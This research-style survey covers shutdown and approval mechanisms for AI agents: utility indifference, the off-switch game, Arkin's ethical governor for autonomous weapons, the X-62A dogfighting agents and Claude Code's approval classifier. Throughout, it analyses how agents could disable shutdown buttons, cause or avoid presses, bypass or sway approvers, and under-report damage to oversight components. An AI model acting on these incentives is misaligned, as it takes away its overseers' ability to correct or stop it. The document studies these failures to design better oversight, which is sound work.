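$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

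The first part of $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent still shuts down after a press, because $f$ depends only on the earlier action and can't affect the choice between shutting down and carrying on. Before a press, each action is worth $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$ whether or not a press follows. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will therefore not accept any loss of normal utility just to change the chance of a press.

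### What the agent stops caring about

The same proof shows that the agent won't accept any loss to keep the button working. In one example, an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a shutdown command takes any extra effort, the agent will leave that feature out, because the compensation covers whatever it would lose in a shutdown, including any punishment for machines that fail to stop.

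An indifferent agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it doesn't prepare for a shutdown it could foresee, even if operators switch it off every night.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a simple version of indifference can be fragile. The agent will let people shut it down if avoiding the shutdown button would slightly lower its reward, but not if avoiding it would slightly raise its reward. In the database example, suppose removing the approval step frees computing power worth 0.1 points. Asking for approval is worth 10 points and removing the step is worth 10.1, so the agent removes it.

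The agent may have no reason to keep the correction term that compensates it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, note that deleting the term would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest making the correction very slightly generous, so that the agent has a small reason to keep it.

Basing the compensation on what happens when nobody presses the button can also give the agent a reason to cause a press. Suppose a coin toss earns the agent 10 points for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the compensation for a press is 10 and the agent expects 10 points either way. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. A more capable agent might take wild gambles and get itself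 shut down whenever one failed. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the compensation might solve this problem, but they consider the agent's neglect of the button harder to fix.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate some alternatives with a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Only adults should get wristbands, and the robot earns points for serving people who have them. It does best by giving everyone a wristband, in effect granting itself permission to serve them. This earns it 0.99 points per customer on average, compared with 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. One solution is to count the drinks reward only for the 1% of customers whose age a person happens to check. The robot can't affect who is in that group or how old they are, so it goes back to judging age as well as it can. This solution has a similar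 purpose to compensation, but it depends on checks that the agent can't influence.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference leads to an agent that follows shutdown instructions in a weak sense if, among other conditions, the person stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent and anything it has built. An indifferent agent has no reason to protect most of these conditions.

### An agent that doesn't know what people want

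In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues try to give the agent a positive reason to accept a veto. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is, they will allow the action only when it is worth +10, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

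The robot would therefore give up as much as 6 points to repair a broken off switch. It would also lose by influencing the person to approve everything, because its expected value would fall from 6 to −2. Compensation provides neither incentive. The robot has both because the person's verdict gives it information about its own objective. If a coin toss decided whether to stop the robot, deferring could never beat the better of acting and switching off. The database agent was in a similar position, since its reward for the repair was 10 regardless of what the approver knew.

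In general, if $U$ is the unknown value of the action and the person always decides correctly, the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\big\}$$

The gain is the smaller of the benefit the robot would miss by switching off and the harm it would risk by acting, which are 6 and 8 in the example. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

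The gain shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Suppose they give the wrong answer at rate $e$, in either direction.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Switching off | Deferring | Deferring is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | e is below 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | e is below 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1e | e is below 0.02 |

A confident robot therefore tolerates fewer mistakes. In the second row, it bypasses the person because they refuse good actions. If the person approved half of the bad actions but never refused a good one, deferring would still be worth 8, compared with 7 for acting. So an overcautious approver can give the robot a reason to act alone, while a careless one only makes asking less useful.

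Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes ignore a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, an assumption that favors deference more than a fixed error rate does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

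Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their model allows only one decision, and the person's verdict is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn the answer elsewhere might disable the switch first and then find out whether the action was good.

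### Approvers who make mistakes

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a small rate of user error is enough to make a robot act without asking. The robot estimates that booking a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the user gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value. People could easily exceed that rate, since they mishear questions, lie and misjudge their own wishes.

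The original result resembles a theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. Neth points out that deferring also gives the choice to the user. The robot might want to hear the user's answer but still book the hotel after a no. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or doubt that they will draw the right conclusions from evidence, can reasonably refuse even the information.

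One reply is that a robot should not defer to someone who is probably wrong. Neth agrees, provided the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. Now they have to specify the robot's beliefs about those preferences correctly, which seems just as hard to me. The objection rules out a guarantee that the robot will defer, but uncertainty can still help, since a robot with decent beliefs would defer in many cases.

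### When the agent knows something the approver doesn't

Even a person who reasons perfectly may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has some code that will delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

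| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the person should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is for the new system.

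Here the bypass helps the person, because both sides want exactly the same thing. If the assistant's goals were slightly wrong, the same freedom could do harm. If the assistant could report everything it knows, deferring every time would be optimal and would raise the average to 2. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a partial improvement, either giving the person more information or letting the assistant send one more message, makes the assistant defer less. They also find that if the person ignores what the assistant's decision to ask implies, the assistant can benefit from keeping the person less informed, which gives it an incentive to influence them even though the two share a goal.

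### A mistake in the reward model

Carey's more basic objection is that an uncertain agent considers only the possibilities its designers gave it, and these may all be wrong. In Carey's example, a plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The person knows the plan's value. But one agent in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it thinks the plan is worth either 2 or 54.

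The faulty agent follows the plan whatever the person says, because both values it considers possible are better than 1. An order to shut down can only change which of the two it believes is correct. In 5% of cases the plan is actually worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since the best possible result is 2, no instructions can make the average positive.

A hard-coded override fixes this version. The person orders the safe alternative and shuts down any agent that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the place where the override works if it can. Carey recommends a small, carefully verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system has serious errors, and a slight incentive for the agent to keep it. Carey thinks this combination, again a gate but with a reward for leaving it alone, is feasible but doesn't build one.

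### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has looked for a solution that needs neither compensation nor uncertainty about human wishes. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent in Thornley's model tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

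Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Suppose it can earn 5 points before an early shutdown or 12 before a late one. It prefers 6 points to 5 if both end early, and 13 to 12 if both end late, but has no preference between an early 5 and a late 12. This differs from indifference, because an agent indifferent between those two would prefer an early 6 to a late 12. A small bonus would therefore give the indifferent agent a reason to seek shutdown, while Thornley's agent would still have no preference.

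If preventing a shutdown loses this agent a point whether it stops early or late, it should leave the button alone. Clark notes that this doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal. As with compensation, though, the agent would prefer to dismantle the button if doing so earned it slightly more however long it ran.

A reward called DReST is designed to train this behaviour. The agent plays a series of short games in which it collects coins and can delay the end. Its reward falls when it repeats a game length, so it does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can in each game. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds, and the agents learned to collect coins effectively and vary the length. This is some evidence that training can produce the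 intended pattern of choices. But an agent that chooses evenly will sometimes delay the end when it loses nothing by doing so, so this pattern isn't the same as obedience.

Thorstad argues that solutions like this make agents considerably less useful, and questions whether the problem is serious enough to justify that. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to continue its work but prefer to stop once somebody asks.

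For the database agent, the larger limitation is that most vetoes don't end the episode. If the approver refuses a repair and the agent carries on with other work, the episode can last just as long as if the repair had been approved. The agent may then prefer approval to refusal as strongly as any other agent would, and Thornley's proposal doesn't reduce its incentive to influence the approver.

### From models to trained agents

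Some closely related designs exist in software. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat safe interruptibility as an example of indifference, so the clearest trained examples are probably the Q-learning agents that ignored their off switch in grid worlds.

Developers could also try compensation on a language model. In the earlier group of ten attempts, crediting the two refusals with 10 points each would raise the average for asking from 6 to 10, compared with 7 for bypass, so training would favour asking. But the trainers would have to guess what each refused command would have earned, and the model would learn nothing from refusals about which commands to avoid.

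The off-switch game is further from practice. Neth observes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility under uncertainty about human preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses real machine learning models to confirm that an AI must be uncertain about the person's utility if it is to leave its off switch alone, but it still analyses a game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) drops the built-in uncertainty and lets an agent learn from its rewards when to act and when to ask. Such an agent is easier to train, but its willingness to ask depends on getting those rewards right.

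Ordinary training might also produce corrigible agents without any of these constructions. Clark describes Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable, with the agent helping to correct its own remaining errors. Clark finds the mechanism plausible but knows of no result that settles whether training produces such agents or ones that protect their existing goals.

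## How do armed forces build human authorization into autonomous weapons?

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. Commanders write them for people, who have to interpret them on the spot. An autonomous weapon needs some of them in a form that software can check, such as a map of the permitted area, a list of permitted target types, an authorization to fire and a way to abort. In most of the designs that armed forces and their researchers have published, these checks can stop the weapon, but it does not learn from being refused. The main exception is US experiments with AI fighter pilots, where engineers also included some safety rules in the training.

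### Turning orders into software

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe three existing ways to keep people accountable for an armed unmanned vehicle. Commanders can mark out a "kill box", an area where the vehicle may release weapons once it has identified its target and received authority. They can choose the targets beforehand and clear the vehicle to fire when it arrives. Or they can use "command by negation", in which the vehicle picks and attacks targets while a person watches and can override it.

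If the radio fails, a vehicle that needs authorization to fire holds its fire, but one under command by negation carries on because no operator has stopped it. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone had an incentive to attack its operator only because it was allowed to fire unless the operator objected.

Arkin and colleagues point out that badly worded or badly explained rules of engagement have contributed to soldiers' deaths and to violations of the laws of war. Software adds another step, because one person writes the rule and another translates it for the machine. Arkin and colleagues want both people to be responsible for the result. A permitted area is easy to translate into coordinates, but whether an attack would do too much harm for its military value is a matter of judgement, and the software can only compare estimates.

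### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the rules of engagement. The weapon's designers must ensure that it allows commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

That phrase doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. The weapon counts as operator-supervised if an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, so it can attack without approval unless someone stops it. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, which means it has to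 wait for that selection before attacking.

The Department of Defense's directive requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else end it or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The directive lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure, but it has no separate rule on what a supervised weapon should do when it can't reach its operator. If the weapon is controlled by an agent that maximises its return, what it does by default in that situation could determine whether the agent gains by losing contact.

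In the US, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. Some supervised weapons are exempt, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. The exemption covers defense against sudden or massed attacks, when the supervisor has the least time to veto the weapon's actions.

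The directive also requires protection against tampering, mainly with outsiders in mind. It has no rule about the reward used in training, so a weapon could pass the review whether or not it lost points for each veto. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour. This might expose a weapon that had learned to bypass its operator, but only if the tests gave it the opportunity to do so.

The phrase about human judgement dates from the 2012 version. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) notes in its annotated copy that the wording did not change, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify the ambiguous phrase.

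The 2023 text still appears to be in force. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still calling for an update to the department's definitions. That autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the plans to set it up. A new command would change who runs these weapons but would not by itself change the directive's requirements for them.

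### Arkin's governor

The directive does not prescribe an engineering design. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has published one of the most detailed designs for building the rules into the weapon. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes a component called the ethical governor, which sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It is named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits.

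The governor works with two lists. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for the mission and set out when the robot has to use force. A strike goes ahead only if

$$D \;\wedge\; \Big(\bigwedge_{c \,\in\, C_{\text{forbid}}} \neg c\Big) \;\wedge\; \Big(\bigvee_{c \,\in\, C_{\text{oblige}}} c\Big) \;\wedge\; P$$

where $D$ means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty and $P$ that it can keep the harm in proportion. In words, no prohibition may apply and at least one obligation must. A strike that is merely allowed does not go ahead. To establish $P$, the governor searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that would hit the target with the least damage to anything else. If every combination does too much damage, the robot holds its fire.

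In one simulated test, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral inside a permitted zone. The control software proposed an attack, as it did for every enemy it identified. But one prohibition protected cultural landmarks, including cemeteries, so the governor blocked the attack and told the human commander why. The scenario loosely follows a real case in which the US military decided not to bomb a funeral.

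The governor is a gate. The planning software also receives the reason for a refusal and can look for another course of action, but it isn't trained to make fewer proposals that get refused. The control software in the test would therefore have proposed attacking the next funeral too. It depended completely on the governor to block such attacks, just as the spacecraft agents relied on their gate to enforce the speed limit.

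It also had no incentive to get round the governor, because it wasn't maximising anything. That could change if an armed force replaced it with an agent trained to maximise its total reward while the governor was active. The agent might learn not to propose attacks near cemeteries. But the governor's evidence comes partly from the robot's own sensors, so the agent could also gain if its reports made a prohibited target look permissible.

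Even without such an agent, the design relies heavily on identifying targets correctly. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will eventually do this accurately enough, but concede that the technology of the time could not do so in most situations.

### Two keys to fire, one to stop

Much of the human authorization in this design comes before the mission. Arkin and colleagues (2009) describe a program that shows the operator every obligation to use force, one at a time, with an explanation and related cases. The operator ticks each one, then types their name to accept responsibility. During the mission, the robot may fire without further approval if the governor permits it.

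The operator can still override the governor in either direction, but the two directions have different requirements.

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result | People needed for the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | Two |
| Fire | No | Can fire | |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire | One |

One operator can stop the robot immediately, without reading any explanation. To allow a forbidden strike, two people, ideally the operator and a superior, must give coded authorization, and the system immediately reports the override to higher authorities. The operator must also acknowledge each rule that the strike would break. Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might leave out the override that allows forbidden strikes, so that the system can only err towards not firing.

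The table is an exclusive-or, so an override reverses the governor's decision. Engineers would have to handle this carefully, because the governor might withdraw its permission just as the operator tries to stop the robot. Unless the system required the second person, the operator's signal would then turn "do not fire" into "fire". A separate command that always means stop would be safer.

Both overrides affect only the gate, and the robot learns nothing from either. There is also little evidence that ticking boxes makes operators more careful. In the feasibility test, an experimenter played an untrained user and confirmed that the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The team left the effect on real decisions to later experiments.

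### An adaptor that counts harm

Arkin's third component, the ethical adaptor, responds to harm that the robot has already done. It keeps a number called guilt, although Arkin and colleagues make clear that the robot doesn't feel anything. After a strike, the robot compares the damage with its own earlier estimate. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, guilt rises by

$$a_j\,(\beta_j - \theta), \qquad \beta_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, \beta_{jk} + \tau$$

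The $\beta_{jk}$ measure four kinds of harm from strike $j$: friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, excess noncombatant casualties, and excess civilian building damage, where "excess" means beyond what the target's importance allowed. The weights $\sigma_k$ set how much each kind counts, $\tau$ comes from the operator's feedback, and $\theta$ is a threshold for the robot. The factor $a_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions.

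Each class of weapon has a guilt level at which the robot can no longer use it, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest limits. Suppose, with invented weights, that each noncombatant death counts 20 points, plus 10 more if it exceeds the number allowed for that target, and that $\theta$ and $\tau$ are 0. A strike that unexpectedly kills two noncombatants when none were allowed gives $\beta_j = 60$. With $a_j = 0.75$, guilt rises by 45. If the limit is 30 for bombs and 60 for missiles, the robot loses its bombs. A second such strike raises guilt to 90, and the robot loses its missiles too. On a more important mission with $a_j = 0.25$, the first strike would add only 15, and the robot would keep all its weapons.

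The robot's guilt level cannot fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes. At the maximum level, the robot loses all its weapons until people have reviewed what happened, though it can still do reconnaissance. The team tested the adaptor only in simulation, using values they describe as arbitrary.

After bad results, the adaptor changes what the robot does by tightening the limits on its actions, without training the control software. The software may therefore go on proposing the same attacks, with fewer weapons to carry them out. Guilt resembles the cost that constrained reinforcement learning counts separately from reward, except that a block, rather than training, enforces the limit.

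For an agent that learned from its total reward, guilt would work more like a penalty, because each point of guilt would bring it closer to losing the ability to strike. The agent could respond by doing less harm or by recording less of the harm it does. The adaptor relies partly on the robot's own damage assessment, so an armed force using it with such an agent would want someone else to assess the damage.

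### Safety rules for AI fighter pilots

The US air-combat programme trained its agents by reward. According to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s in the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, and the winner then beat an experienced human pilot. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent in a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet. It lost if it flew below 1,000 feet, a limit known as the hard deck.

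Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, built the agent that came second, which also won all five of its fights against a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The simulator's own reward counted only damage, so they added other terms, including one for flying too low:

$$r_{\text{deck}} = -4\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-1300)/20}}\right]$$

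Here $h$ is the height in feet. The penalty is about 0.03 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200, so the agent starts losing points well before it is low enough to lose the fight. The rule was therefore part of both the reward and the game, but no gate took over the controls to keep the aircraft up. When the agent frequently hit the deck against an opponent, Pope and colleagues took this as a sign that it needed better low-altitude tactics.

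The agent consisted of three flying policies and a fourth that switched between them. All four had the altitude penalty, because switching between policies that were safe on their own could still bring the aircraft too low. Only one had a penalty for getting too close to the opponent. The other two flying policies got no extra reward for approaching from behind, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

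These agents were also trained to give little weight to distant rewards. The flying policies acted 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward one second away counted for about 61% of its value and one ten seconds away for less than 1%. The switching policy discounted rewards more slowly, but a reward a minute away still counted for only about 0.2% of its value. Training like this gives almost no credit for a plan that sacrifices points now for a gain minutes later, and the simulator had no approver to attack anyway.

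DARPA's programme then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing autonomy, which first flew with AI agents in late 2022. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In later dogfights, the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16.

The aircraft had safeguards outside the agent. Pilots sat on board, and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the "safety trip system" with allowing rapid tests of new agents. Breaking Defense (2024) also mentions fail-safes.

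Engineers also built some rules into the training. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers added the rule, and the company says precision and safety improved at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that the agents learned from "billions" of simulations under various conditions and mission rules of engagement.

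The programme therefore did both, but the public accounts don't make clear how the two fitted together. A constraint "in the training" could be a penalty, a limit on a separate cost or a restriction on the available actions, and each gives an agent different incentives. Search (2025) reports in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the teams had to work with fixed observations, actions, tasks and training methods, so they may have had little choice about how to impose the constraint. The results of the first dogfights are classified.

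The more important gap is the lack of information about blocked attempts. The Debrief quotes Colonel James Valpiani, the head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that the agents never violated the training rules. This could mean that they never tried to, or that a pilot or the safety system sometimes stepped in first. In the Atari experiments, agents kept attempting forbidden moves while a gate blocked every one, so a lack of violations with safeguards on doesn't show how an agent would fly without them. The published rules also mostly concern safe flying, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has to ask a person for permission to fire.

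Other work with the same aircraft tested the gate separately. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* describes a simulation in which a filter adjusted the commands of a controller trained by reinforcement learning to avoid collisions and forbidden areas. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of real flights with a related filter. The filter passed all 14 tests, including some in which a human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. This is good evidence that the filter works even when given bad commands, but the pilot could only move the controls, not interfere with the filter itself.

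### Frozen and retrained weapons

A weapon's software may stay fixed once it is in use, in which case an operator's refusals don't change how it chooses later strikes. The weapon can't learn to avoid vetoes in the field, although it may have learned to do so in simulation if the training included them. In a 2025 project, for instance, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles in simplified simulations and then flew them in the X-62A, Aerospace America reports. Agents trained this way carry the habits the simulation rewarded into the real aircraft.

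Retraining on field data could bring pilot takeovers into an agent's reward. The Air Force Research Laboratory official said that the X-62A team could update an agent with data from a flight and fly the new version within hours. If the data include pilot takeovers, the effect depends on how the engineers treat them. The engineers could leave the takeovers out, use them as examples of bad flying, or let the points lost count against whatever the agent did beforehand. With the last choice, the agent could learn to avoid the takeover instead of the dangerous manoeuvre that led to it. The team's choice does not appear in the public accounts.

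People can also decide how a veto should change the training, as Shield AI's engineers did when they turned the pilots' complaint into a rule about closing speed. This is slower than feeding every refusal into the reward, but it lets someone ask why the pilot objected.

The Department of Defense requires new tests after changes to a weapon system in service, to make sure its safety features still work. If the algorithms change substantially from what the senior officials approved, the system needs a new review. These rules would be hard to apply to a weapon that updates itself after every mission, but the directive doesn't ban such weapons. It even requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon to correct unintended behaviour.

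Arkin and colleagues are stricter. They allow the rules that govern the robot to change between missions, provided the operator sees an explanation first, but rule out any changes through learning during a mission. They also advise against neural networks and similar methods in the ethical components, because nobody can inspect what such a system has learned as they can read a list of rules.

### When the approver is the weak point

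All these arrangements depend on the approver judging each proposal carefully, which someone with too little time, too many proposals or too much trust in the machine may not do. Suppose a targeting system proposes 1,000 targets and 2% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets 2 of the 20 through, while one who catches 25% lets 15 through. Experience may not make the second reviewer more careful, because approving everything would be right 98% of the time.

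In January 2023 the Test Pilot School used simulators to examine how well pilots and agents were aligned, and DARPA planned flights to calibrate the pilots' trust. But a pilot watching one aircraft has an easier job than a person reviewing a long list of targets.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people work on targets at once, so this isn't the time each one received. If ten teams had divided the work equally, with no targets prepared in advance, each would have had about 14 minutes per target.

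One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

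If the reported causes are right, Minab is a case of poor human review and not evidence that an AI agent had an incentive to influence or bypass anyone. None of those causes involves a system rewarded for getting approval, and an old map or database can mislead a reviewer without one.

An agent may have little incentive to influence or bypass an approver who reviews poorly. Suppose an agent earned 10 points for every strike and its approver already agreed to 98% of them. Influencing or bypassing the approver could gain it at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per proposal, so even a small penalty would outweigh the gain. Changing the agent's reward would not prevent deaths from wrong approvals, but giving reviewers more time, newer intelligence and the freedom to refuse might.

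International rules may eventually cover some of this. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to write the text and that the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

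CNAS describes "appropriate levels of human judgment" as central to the US position in the UN talks. If the experts at those talks adopt that wording without defining it, a state could comply by having a person approve every target, no matter how little time that person had to assess it.

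## What do deployed AI agents do when they are refused?

Deployed agents often respond to a refusal by finding a safer way to do the task or asking the user what to do next, but in other cases they have worked around the restriction. AI companies have described both responses in some detail, but there seem to be no published figures for how often each occurs. There is better data on approvers, which shows that people approve most of the dangerous commands they review, even when the agent has done nothing to influence the decision.

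### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before many of these actions. The user's veto is outside the reward, because a refusal stops the action but does not penalize the model at the time.

Claude Code users rarely refuse a prompt. They approved 93% of prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do say no when a question seems worth reading.

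Many users also disable approval prompts themselves. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). An automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

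| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Asking a person to check everything the classifier allowed would have caught only six more dangerous commands. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones. The testers also became less careful as they worked, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

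The experimenters wrote the dangerous prompts, so the agent had no part in these failures. As with overloaded military approvers, the gate failed even though no one misled the approver or disabled anything.

The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Data from real use show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose which mode to work in, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the gate from differences in their work.

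### An approver that ignores explanations

Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The classifier checks riskier actions, including most commands, before they run. It skips some actions, such as reading a file, because they can't change anything.

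According to Anthropic, the original version of the classifier made two checks. A quick first check leaned towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsidered whatever the first had flagged. The first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted to reduce interruptions.

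The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might, for example, treat a request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be worse than a person who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends human review for risky changes to important systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure.

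The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. In a causal diagram, this deletes the arrow from the agent's arguments to the verdict but keeps the one from its actions. Performance also fell when the classifier could read the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions.

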